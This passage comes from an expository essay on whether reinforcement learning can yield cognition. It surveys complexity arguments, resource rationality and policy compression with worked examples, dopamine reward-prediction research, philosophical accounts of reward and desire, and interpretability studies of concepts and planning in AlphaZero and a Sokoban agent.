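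These results give imperfection a more important role than any argument about living bodies did. In Hanna and Corrado's model, thinking helps only because the agent's immediate responses are not yet good enough. This imperfection is incomplete learning, which every RL agent starts with, so nobody has to add it. Their optimal agent can store the best action for every situation, which no real agent could do in a large environment. Hanna and Corrado suggest that an agent with limited capacity might forget skills it seldom uses and have to think to use its remaining skills in new ways. If so, thinking would remain useful after long training, but they leave this for future work.

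### Is learning human-like cognition intractable?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that no machine-learning method could feasibly produce human-like cognition from data. They imagine an engineer who has as many examples as she wants of what people did in different situations. Her method has to produce a program of limited length that behaves as a person might, and does so meaningfully more often than chance.

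Van Rooij and colleagues prove that a fast method for the engineer's task could also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem is to decide, given a source of examples, whether some short program fits them perfectly or every short program does no better than guessing. It is at least as hard as every problem in a large class called NP, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve all of those. If they are right, the engineer's task has no fast method either, and the time it takes would soon become astronomical as situations grow more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot obtain cognition this way in practice, but they do not rule out that cognition is computation.

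Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), identifies an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof requires a method that can learn from essentially any source of examples, but human behaviour is one particular source and may have regularities that make it easier to learn. To repair the proof, one would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is a hard case. One would also have to account for each learning system's biases towards certain patterns, which may suit the task.

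Guerzhoy's objection seems to invalidate the proof as it stands, though it does not show that the task is easy. Even without this problem, the theorem would have limited relevance to RL, because the engineer's program must match examples of human behaviour, whereas an RL agent can develop its own way of getting reward. Proving that human-like behaviour is hard to copy would not show that perception, memory and planning are hard to acquire in another form.

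### Flaws or economies

The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks much of the human mind is not worth copying in AI. He lists shaky memory, weak self-control, limited computing power, and biases such as anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to the starting number. In his book *Kluge* (2008), he argued that evolution produced such flaws by building new abilities on top of old ones. For instance, people mix up similar events because they retrieve memories using cues and context, rather than by address as a computer can retrieve a file.

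Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defend the more favourable view, resource rationality, in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They ask which mental procedure best balances the quality of its results against the time and computation it uses.

Anchoring, in which a person's estimate stays too close to a starting point, can result from using limited effort well. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, a person's first guess is 20, and each adjustment halves the remaining error. She loses one point for each unit of error in her final answer and eight points for each adjustment. The first three adjustments reduce the error from 80 to 40, 20 and then 10, so each saves more than eight points. A fourth would save only five, so she stops at 90. Starting from 180, she would stop at 110. Her answer depends on an irrelevant starting point, but adjusting it further would lose her more points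 than it saved.

These explanations make different predictions. If anchoring saves time and effort, people should adjust further when accuracy matters more or when they have more time. If it is an evolutionary leftover, it need not respond this way. Each explanation may turn out to be right for some human flaws. Resource rationality also risks a circularity similar to the one Roitblat complained about, because an ingenious researcher can make any error look optimal by inventing a demand on time or effort. Researchers can avoid this by measuring such demands separately or by using them to predict new behaviour.

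The choice between the two makes less difference to an engineer than it seems. An engineer has no reason to copy an imperfection that is only a leftover, or to stop a computer after three adjustments when it can make a thousand using almost no resources.

In *Less is More*, Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that limits help to produce abilities. They argue that a small working memory forces people to break problems into parts and look for the structure behind the details. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, shows how this might work. The shortest solution for ten discs takes 1,023 moves, which nobody could easily memorise, so someone with a small memory has to find the short rule that generates them all.

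A system with a huge memory could also find the rule, and would benefit from it when given a puzzle with eleven discs. So a limit can encourage abstraction without being necessary for it. Cohen and colleagues offer mainly a position and suggestive findings from neuroscience. A fair test would compare learners that differ only in whether they have the limit.

### Policy compression

An agent that responds differently to every situation must use a lot of information about its situation to choose its actions. Policy compression, which Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman developed as a mathematical theory of human and animal choice, assumes that the agent can use only a limited amount of this information. The agent therefore simplifies its policy by responding similarly in different situations.

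Let P(s) be how often each situation s occurs, π(a|s) the probability that the agent takes action a in it, and P(a) how often the agent takes that action overall. P(a) represents the agent's habit. The information that actions carry about situations is

I = Σ P(s) π(a|s) ln[π(a|s) / P(a)]

where the sum is over all situations and actions. If the agent follows its habit whatever the situation, each logarithm is 0 and so is I. The agent maximises

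average Q(s, a) − (1/β) I

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, as in Q-learning, and β (beta) sets the penalty for using information. A smaller β means a larger penalty, so habit counts for more.

To find the best policy in a single situation, take the derivative with respect to π(a|s), with the habit held fixed and a constant λ to make the probabilities add up to 1:

Q(s, a) − (1/β)(ln[π(a|s) / P(a)] + 1) − λ = 0

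Rearranging this gives ln[π(a|s) / P(a)] = βQ(s, a) + a constant that is the same for every action, and therefore

π(a|s) ∝ P(a) exp(βQ(s, a))

The agent starts from its habit and shifts towards the better actions, and it shifts further when β is larger.

For example, a postal worker might put 80 per cent of letters into a domestic chute and 20 per cent into a foreign chute. When a letter for abroad arrives, the value Q of the foreign chute is higher by 1. If β is 1, the weight of the domestic chute is 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8, and the weight of the foreign chute is 0.2 × e¹ ≈ 0.54. She picks the foreign chute with a probability of 0.54 / 1.34, or about 40 per cent, so she makes a mistake about six times out of ten even though her Q is correct. If β were 3, she would be right 83 per cent of the time. When a domestic letter arrives, the chute she uses most is also the better one, and she is right 92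 per cent of the time even with β at 1.

The calculation holds her habit fixed, but over a longer period her habit has to match her behaviour. With these numbers, it does so if about 36 per cent of the letters are for abroad. She then sorts 73 per cent of all letters correctly. Scoring 1 for each correct letter and subtracting the penalty for using information, which is about 0.07, gives her an average of 0.66. If she always used the domestic chute, she would avoid the penalty but score only 0.64. Perfect sorting would score 1 but incur a penalty of about 0.65, leaving 0.35. With information penalised at this rate, she does better by making some mistakes than by making none.

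### Why the errors need not be human

Every real agent has finite memory, time and energy, so it will make errors in a complex enough environment. Any agent that engineers build will therefore have some limits, whether or not they want them. This does not show that cognition needs limits, just as the fact that every real agent has mass does not show that cognition needs mass.

The errors depend on which resource is scarce. In policy compression, they lean towards common actions because information about the situation is limited. If a sorting machine had perfect information but could store only one rule, it might send every letter down the domestic chute, missorting all the foreign letters without any randomness. A machine with plenty of memory but a slow camera might make most of its mistakes when letters arrived quickly. A machine could also reproduce the postal worker's random errors by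 using a random number generator.

Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, similarly argues that parts of human cognition result from the particular limits of human memory, senses, speed and energy, and that two systems can perform equally well under very different limits. He proposes measuring a system's capability separately from how closely its limits resemble human ones. The draft sets out a research programme and reports no results, but the distinction is useful. An engineer who wants a machine to make human mistakes has to find out which resources are scarce for people and what people give up to use each one. If the aim is only a machine that can perceive, remember and decide, the machine's own limits are enough, though it may make some mistakes that no person would.

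## Evidence from brains and behaviour: whether humans and animals are reinforcement learners

People who think RL can produce cognition sometimes point to themselves as proof. Their argument is short:

1. Humans have cognition.
2. Humans are reinforcement learners.
3. So a reinforcement learner can have cognition.

The argument is valid, and nobody disputes the first premise. If the second is also true, learning from reward is compatible with cognition, and we can't deny that a system thinks just because it learns that way. But the argument doesn't show that RL is enough for cognition. Humans are also mammals, which shows that a mammal can have cognition but not that being a mammal produces it. Language or inherited brain structure might account for most of human thought, and RL for very little. The argument also doesn't show that cognition is possible without biology, because every human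 learner has a living body and unreliable nerve cells.

The value of the conclusion also depends on how one reads the second premise. On a weak reading, some part of the brain learns by RL, perhaps the part that forms habits. Thinking could then happen in other parts that don't learn this way, so the premise would give someone sceptical about reward little reason to change their mind. On a strong reading, reward also trains how people plan and reason. Most of the evidence from brains bears on the weak reading.

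### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that certain nerve cells, or neurons, release to influence other neurons. Researchers had several reasons to connect it with reward before they knew what the dopamine neurons were signalling. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong its effects. Rats will press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways through an electrode, and often prefer this to food or sex. Drugs that block dopamine receptors make animals slower to learn to press a bar for food.

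Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light. Each type of response appeared in 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons.

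These neurons fired as a reward prediction error would predict. Unexpected juice produces a positive error. Once a light predicts the juice, the error moves to the light, because nothing predicts the light. If the predicted juice doesn't arrive, the error is negative. A neuron that responded to anything pleasant would have kept firing at the juice even after the light predicted it. Timing also mattered, since the neurons fired at an expected drop again when experimenters delivered it half a second early or late.

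The same idea explains a result called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then starts to accompany the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts all the food, so there is no error to learn from. Blocking is weaker evidence than the recordings because data on animal learning inspired the temporal-difference method, while nobody designed the method to match dopamine neurons.

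Schultz and colleagues also described what their model left out. To predict when the juice would come, the model gave the light a separate adjustable weight for every moment after it appeared, and they admitted that virtually nothing was known about how a brain might do this. Dopamine neurons mostly ignored unpleasant events such as a puff of air to the hand, so punishment probably requires another system. A single error signal does not distinguish between kinds of reward, and an animal relying on it alone might learn to approach food when thirsty.

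Individual dopamine neurons can fit the theory less well than the population does. In 44 neurons from control rats, *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* found significant responses to unexpected rewards in 13 and to missing rewards in 7, although the population's firing changed in the predicted directions. The dependence on the hippocampus, which is important for memory, suggests that the error signal draws on more than a stored value for each cue.

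Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They found that dopamine neurons in rats respond to a cue that has never come before a reward, if the rat can infer that the cue is valuable. For example, if a rat learns that a tone comes before a light, and later that the light predicts food, it can infer that the tone predicts food too. A simple model-free learner would give the tone no value, because no reward ever followed it. This finding gives the strong reading some support, since using a model to infer value is closer to reasoning than looking up a stored value.

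### A spread of predictions

In the standard theory, every dopamine neuron signals how much a reward differs from the same average prediction. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) tested an alternative from AI called distributional RL, in which a system learns many predictions of the same reward, some higher than others. To get this spread, a designer gives each predictor separate learning rates for positive errors (α⁺) and negative errors (α⁻).

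Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 10 or 0. A prediction V settles where the average pull upwards equals the average pull downwards:

α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V

so V = 10α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻). With equal rates, V settles at the average, 5. A predictor that learns three times as fast from positive errors settles at 7.5, and one that learns three times as fast from negative errors settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 would then produce a negative error in the first of these unequal predictors and a positive error in the second.

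If the brain works like this, the same reward should make some dopamine neurons fire faster and others slower. Dabney and colleagues looked for this in existing recordings from six mice that had received drops of liquid in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in random order. When the drop was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 fired significantly below it. These differences were consistent across trials. The drop size at which a neuron's response switched from below its normal rate to above it in one half of the trials predicted where it switched in the other half.

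Another five mice had smelled odours that signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of a reward. Of 31 neurons, 10 had a significantly "optimistic" response to the 50 per cent odour, closer to their response to the 90 per cent one, and 9 had a significantly "pessimistic" response. Chance alone would produce about 3 such neurons. Dabney and colleagues used the neurons' turning points and the steepness of their responses to reconstruct roughly how often each size of reward occurred.

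The samples are small, but the theory predicted several separate features of the data, including that neurons more sensitive to positive errors would have higher turning points. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports the same relationship in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, so it is not limited to dopamine neurons or to mice.

Earlier researchers had noticed that dopamine neurons differed in how they responded to good and bad surprises, but treated the differences as incidental or as measurement error. If Dabney and colleagues are right, these apparent imperfections carry information that engineers would lose if they copied the brain but made all the neurons identical. However, engineers had already built the same feature into software without relying on noise, and it can at least double the performance of deep RL systems.

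### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that when something important happens, an animal searches its memory for what came before it and checks whether a cue preceded it more often than chance would explain. The animal therefore learns backwards, whereas everything discussed so far assumes that it learns forwards, from a cue to the reward that may follow.

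Suppose a bell rings 100 times a day, and an animal is fed only after 10 of the rings. Looking forwards, food follows 10 per cent of the rings, while looking back, a ring came before 100 per cent of the meals. The animal can convert the second figure into the first with Bayes' rule, by multiplying it by the number of meals and dividing by the number of rings: 100% × 10 / 100 = 10%. Looking back may take less effort, because rewards are much rarer than things that might predict them. Jeong and colleagues call their algorithm ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". In their account, dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth finding.

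Both theories explain the classic recordings, so the researchers ran eleven tests on which the theories disagree. They measured dopamine release in mice, in the nucleus accumbens core, where the evidence for prediction errors is strongest. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, every 12 seconds on average. The prediction error should be largest for the first drops and shrink a little as the mice learn to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they were not just slow to discover that they liked sugar.

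Several other results also went against the standard theory:

- When a tone came three seconds before the sugar, the dopamine response to the tone had reached its peak by the time the mice began licking in anticipation. The standard theory expects the two to develop together.
- When the delay increased permanently from three seconds to nine, the mice changed when they licked, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. Discounting should have reduced it.
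- In a sequence of two cues and then a reward, the experimenters suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. The standard theory predicts that the mice will learn nothing, but all of them did.

They also stopped giving the sugar after the tone. The mice soon stopped licking, but the tone kept producing a dopamine response long afterwards. A learner with a single stored value for the tone would reduce it to zero, and would have to relearn it from scratch if the sugar came back. Animals relearn much faster. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) confirms that presenting a cue without its usual outcome suppresses the behaviour but leaves the memory in place. So some of what looks like forgetting in animals is not memory loss, and making a network's values fade would not reproduce it.

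*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) replied directly with an experiment on mice. The mice learned that a cue predicted a reward, then received extra rewards, which came without warning for some mice and after a different cue for others. In both cases the original cue preceded a smaller share of all the rewards, so an animal that learns by looking back from rewards to the cues before them should respond to it less. But licking and dopamine responses to the original cue fell only when the extra rewards came without warning.

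Temporal-difference learning can explain this if the wait between trials counts as a situation with its own value. If the cue is worth 10 and waiting is worth 0, the cue produces a prediction error of 10, ignoring the small effect of discounting. If unannounced rewards raise the value of waiting to 4, the error falls to 6. If a second cue announces the extra rewards, that cue acquires their value and waiting stays near 0.

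Much of this dispute is therefore about how an animal divides its experience into situations. Jeong and colleagues had already complained that defenders of the standard theory can choose these situations so freely that no result could refute it. But it is reasonable to count the wait as a situation, and ANCCR incorrectly predicts one result of the 2025 experiment. That experiment doesn't explain why the response to random drops of sugar grew, or how the mice learned while their dopamine was suppressed, so neither theory yet explains all the data well.

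If ANCCR is correct, the mice are still learning from experience how to get rewards. They are reinforcement learners in the broad sense, because they solve the problem that defines the field, but they don't use the method that most engineers use. Jeong and colleagues also say that their results are compatible with prediction errors in general, and that their own account includes errors about how often events occur. Supporters of RL would still lose some evidence, because the more the brain's method differs from Q-learning, the less we can infer from human cognition about what Q-learning might produce.

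### Learning from reward without values

In 2025, the psychologist Anne Collins challenged the second premise more directly with a model of human reward-based learning that combines working memory with habit and has no RL values.

Suppose you have to learn which of three buttons goes with each of several pictures. Working memory holds the button that was right last time. Habit strengthens whichever button you press for a picture, right or wrong. Neither process stores how much reward to expect from a button, and habit alone could easily keep you pressing a wrong one. Together they can look very much like RL, because working memory guides you to the right button and repetition then makes pressing it automatic.

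If this is how people do such tasks, a good fit between an RL model and someone's choices is poor evidence that their brain calculates values. The slow improvement that researchers attribute to RL might come from a small working memory filling up and habit taking over. The limits of memory would then help explain how humans learn, although a person who remembered every right answer would do the task better.

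The model is most convincing when feedback is immediate. In chess or a maze, you don't find out right away which move was right, so working memory has little to store. Collins's account could be correct for matching buttons to pictures, and values could still play a role in longer tasks.

### From reward learning to a theory of mind

Philosophers have started to use this research to explain mental states. Haas assumes that RL is present to some degree in biological minds, but says that one can drop the assumption that the brain directly carries out RL algorithms. She thinks it is enough for RL to be a useful framework for thinking about decisions. Her approach therefore doesn't depend on settling the disputes about dopamine, but it is also less useful for defending the second premise, because RL could be a useful way to describe people even if they aren't reinforcement learners.

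Her best example for the strong reading is binocular rivalry. If you show a face to one of a person's eyes and a house to the other, the person usually sees the two alternately rather than as a mixture. When experimenters reward people for one of the images, it tends to appear first or last longer, and when they punish people for one, the other tends to dominate. Haas argues that perception therefore serves action as well as accuracy. The experiments show that reward affects perception, which is a cognitive process, but they don't show that people learned to perceive by RL.

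Haas also proposes that to desire something is to unconsciously assign it a reward or an expected value. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder had earlier identified desire with reward alone, which covers things people want for their own sake, such as a parent's happiness. Haas's version also covers things people want as a means to something else, such as catching a bus. She defines desire for organisms, but if the definition is right, a program that assigns values in the same way would seem to have something like a desire.

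Sripada takes the second premise most seriously. He defends the claim that human agency has an RL architecture, and cites RL models of choosing between sums of money, making moral choices, moving the body, directing attention, deciding what to let into working memory, and deliberating. The last three matter most here because, if reward trains people to manage their attention and memory, it trains at least part of their thinking, as the strong reading requires. But a model of deliberation can fit the data without being true, as Collins's work suggests for simpler tasks, and Sripada himself calls it an open empirical question whether humans are RL agents.

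### Why an RL agent cannot learn new ultimate aims

At the UMass Amherst symposium in May 2026, Sripada described an uncomfortable consequence of his claim. He imagined an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. The agent might get grapes by accident or because it does not know which route leads to the cheese, but if its values are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will always choose the cheese.

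Learning cannot change this preference. An RL agent revises its values and policy by comparing results with the reward function. No result can count as evidence that grapes deserve the higher reward, because the reward function determines what counts as a good result. Sripada points out that in all machine learning, the system adjusts itself to meet an objective, and this adjustment never changes the objective. So an agent that starts with a bad reward function cannot knowingly and competently do good instead, and cannot learn to want to. He concludes that such an agent is not truly responsible for what it does, and that the same is true of humans if they are RL agents.

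He considers several ways out:

- A higher-order reward function could choose among possible reward functions. Then the higher-order one is fixed, and the problem returns.
- The agent could sometimes act at random. That makes it less predictable, but does not give it any control over its aims.
- The agent could have the abstract aim of doing whatever morality requires, and work out the details by reasoning. But another agent could start with the aim of doing whatever its selfish interests require. It might reason its way to the same moral principle and have no motive to follow it.
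- People who start with different beliefs can come to agree if they see enough evidence, so perhaps agents with different rewards could too. Sripada replies that beliefs correspond to an agent's values, which do change with experience. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which one judges beliefs, and evidence does not change that.

The second reply is relevant to the brain's imperfections. Noise does not free people from their programming, because adding noise to an agent that loves cheese only makes it pursue cheese less reliably.

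Human aims do seem to change, and Sripada tries to accommodate this. A child who enjoys the company of his father and friends, and likes watching athletes, may become attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team. After that, the team's victories are rewarding in themselves. Sripada holds that only the inborn basis for such attachments has to be fixed. This makes his claim about humans more plausible but harder to test, since one can explain almost any new passion by an inborn liking for something. Someone confident that people can learn new ultimate aims could also reverse the argument and conclude that humans are not RL agents.

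### What plays the part of reward in people

Sripada's argument assumes that people have something like a reward function. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at the same symposium, De Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what it could be. In a standard RL system, the reward is both the signal that corrects the agent's values and what the agent ultimately tries to get. De Font-Reaulx doubts that any one thing is both in people.

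The inborn signals that food, sex and injury produce are simple enough to drive learning, but they make strange ultimate aims. If they were our ultimate aims, science and love would be worth pursuing only for the rewarding signals they produced, and the best possible life would be to sit pressing a button that produced those signals directly. People tend to see similar behaviour, such as compulsive scrolling on a phone, as a problem, and they can resist it. The goals people set for themselves, such as seeing their children flourish, are better ultimate aims, but people have to acquire them somehow. If they learn them, that learning needs a target, which is the role the goals were supposed to fill.

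De Font-Reaulx therefore treats inborn reward signals as evidence about a further quantity, which he calls basic value and which the mind tries to estimate and obtain. He compares this with sight. You use the light on your retina to judge how far away a tree is, but you see the tree's distance, not the state of your retina. Similarly, the taste of a doughnut is evidence that it is worth eating. If you then read that it contains 600 calories, you may immediately want it less, even if you have never had a bad experience with doughnuts. A button that produced reward signals would be like an optical illusion, and someone who knew how it worked could discount the signals.

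Temporal-difference learning still works in this arrangement. The agent uses the signal in place of r in the update rule, and under fairly standard conditions its values become correct as long as the signal equals basic value on average. An agent with a systematically wrong signal, such as one whose basic value was healthy eating but whose signal was sweetness, would never learn the right values from the signal alone.

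It is hard to say what determines an agent's basic value. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation, and denies that anything in the world has to correspond to it. In his example, Kurt tries to maximise holiness, and we can explain what he does even if nothing is holy. But to call sweetness a misleading signal, we need some fact that makes healthy eating the agent's real target. If that fact can come only from the agent's motivation, and the agent is strongly motivated to eat sugar, it is not obvious that the agent is making a mistake.

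If de Font-Reaulx is right, Sripada's cheese-lover is a poor model of a person. The ultimate target stays fixed, as Sripada says it must, but a person can discover they were wrong about how cheese relates to it. Humans would then be unusual reinforcement learners. In a standard one, the reward is the target, so an agent that found a button producing unlimited reward would have no reason to stop pressing it.

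## Inspection of trained agents: what reward alone has produced

Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the cells in a working brain, and they cannot look up which rule trained it. Researchers who study an artificial agent know how it learned, can read the activity of every unit in its network, and can replay a situation with any unit changed. They can therefore look for concepts or plans inside a trained policy, instead of inferring them from behaviour that well-trained value estimates might also produce.

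### Reading a network and changing it

A unit's activity is a number, so the state of a network at any moment is a long list of numbers. Probing tests whether that list contains a piece of information in a simple form. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chess network represents an attack on its queen. They run thousands of positions through the network, record the activity, and label each position by whether the queen is under attack. They fit a probe, which is a formula that multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results. With activities of 2, 0 and 1 and weights of 1, −4 and 3, the total is 5, and a total above 4 might indicate an attack. If the probe also gives the right answers for new positions, the network's activity carries that information.

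This does not show that the network uses the information. You could estimate the time of day from the charge left in someone's phone, but the phone does not use its battery level to set the clock. A probe can also compute the information itself. The positions of the pieces determine whether a queen is under attack, so a complex enough probe could work it out from the raw board. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and checking that it does better with the network's activity than with the raw input.

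In an intervention, researchers change the network's activity and check whether its behaviour changes. If they add the pattern for an attacked queen, and the network then acts to protect a queen that is safe, the pattern affects its decisions. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, but it can mislead. The altered activity may be unlike anything that arose in training, and the network may then behave oddly for reasons unrelated to queens. Researchers therefore check that random changes of the same size do not have the same effect, and that the behaviour changes in the way they predicted.

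### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and a network with random weights. The network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. The designers wrote a search procedure that uses these estimates to explore sequences of moves, so AlphaZero's ability to look many moves ahead did not come from reward. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favoured and the results of the games. What the network learned about chess is more interesting, because its training included no human games.

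In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players use, such as king safety and mobility. They took many of these concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written rules for scoring positions, and added 116 of their own. Using positions from 100,000 recorded games, they probed each of the network's 20 main layers at many points over a million training steps.

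They measured success with r², which is 1 if the probe predicts a concept perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall score, r² was very low early in training, began to rise after 16,000 steps, and passed 0.75 in the middle layers by 64,000. Many other concepts began to appear around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing fast. A second training run gave very similar results.

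The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. So the network looks at least one move ahead before the search begins.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest out. In 12 of these, the estimate was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore a capture that is about to happen, because its search will deal with it. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, sometimes halfway through an exchange of pieces, so its network has to take the capture into account. The probe had picked up information in AlphaZero's network that Stockfish's score left out.

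Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to read. Others, including threats, were easier to read in the early layers than in later ones. The network may use them as intermediate steps and then discard them, or store them in a form that a simple probe misses.

McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes show correlation, not causation. They also explain why it is hard to test for causation by editing the board. A pinned queen shields its own king, so moving it out of danger would put the king in check, and an experimenter could not tell which change the network was responding to.

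Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, changed the network's activity instead. They used a standard set of puzzles with 100 positions for each strategic theme. For each theme, they found a direction in the activity, meaning a particular combination of units, and pushed the activity slightly along it. This could make the network solve more puzzles on that theme, with the largest gains from the directions that had worked best as probes. The network therefore seems to use at least some of these concepts when it chooses a move.

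### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

A probe for king safety can only find a concept that people already have. Schut and colleagues also looked for concepts that human players lack. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose in a position with worse lines that it rejected. For each comparison they looked for a direction v, using as few units as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

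at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line and z⁻ its activity along a rejected one. The dot means multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding up, as a probe does. The direction stands for something that the good plan has more of than the bad ones.

Most directions found this way are useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions with the concept, trained it on examples, and kept the concept only if it improved on new positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from human games explained them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

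Four grandmasters, all among the world's best players, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles and went on to solve new ones. Schut and colleagues report the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
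| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke Black into driving it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen profitably several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever".

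Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, and the later puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. The players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

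The study is still good evidence that such a network contains more than what people put into it. Roitblat correctly objects that AlphaZero's designers supplied the moves and the search, but they did not supply these concepts, some of which surprised the best players in the world.

### Planning in Sokoban without a built-in model

Sokoban is a better test of whether reward can produce planning, because researchers have trained agents to play it without giving them a search procedure or a model of the game. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish.

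Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban with a model-free algorithm. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, lost 1 for pushing a box off a target, and lost 0.01 for every step. The network's memory was laid out like the board, with a patch for each square. The network had three layers and ran through them three times before each move.

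Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour. A planner should cope with situations it has never met, learn from relatively few examples, and do better with more time to think. Their agent did well on all three:

- It solved 99 per cent of new levels. An agent whose designers had built in a way of imagining future moves solved 84 per cent.
- After training on only 10,000 levels, it did just 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones. For a smaller version of the network, the gap was 33.5 points.
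- When the researchers made it wait for several steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels.

The third result is the most suggestive of planning, since an agent that only looked up stored responses would not benefit from extra time. But an agent might also improve with time because a complicated set of rules of thumb takes several rounds to settle, and behaviour alone does not distinguish that from planning.

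Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internal activity of an agent of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. For every square on the board, they probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. The correct answers are known only once the level is over, so a successful probe predicts the agent's future moves from its present activity.

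The probes worked much better on the network's activity than on the raw board, even though each one saw only the activity for a single square. When the researchers drew the results as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the agent began with a short, blocked route and replaced it with a longer one. This is the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, and it rests on selected examples. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, its plans also became more accurate on average.

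They then altered the agent's plans in levels designed with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to its activity on squares along the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. When the agent itself had two routes, it took the long one and finished the level in 90 to 99 per cent of tests, depending on which layer they altered. When a box had two routes, the figure was 56 to 81 per cent. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in 28 to 34 per cent of tests for agent routes and 4 to 32 per cent for box routes.

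The researchers pointed out only the start of the long route, and the agent had to work out the rest and still solve the puzzle, so they were not dictating its every move. The evidence is stronger in some layers than in others. In the third layer, altering a box's route worked 81 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for random patterns. In the first layer, the figures were 56 and 32 per cent, and the random results varied a lot.

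The agent's training history fits the same explanation. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose activity predicted the agent's future moves well also solved more levels when they had extra time.

### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the planning procedure through the connections of another network of this design. Its memory consists of 96 maps of the board, which they call channels. In 59 of these, activity on a square represents a future move by the agent or a box, and different channels represent different directions. The network builds a route roughly as follows:

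1. The picture of the board produces activity next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Connections between neighbouring squares extend each piece of route by a square or so at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour going straight on over turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. This travels back along a blocked route and weakens it, so another route can replace it.
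4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

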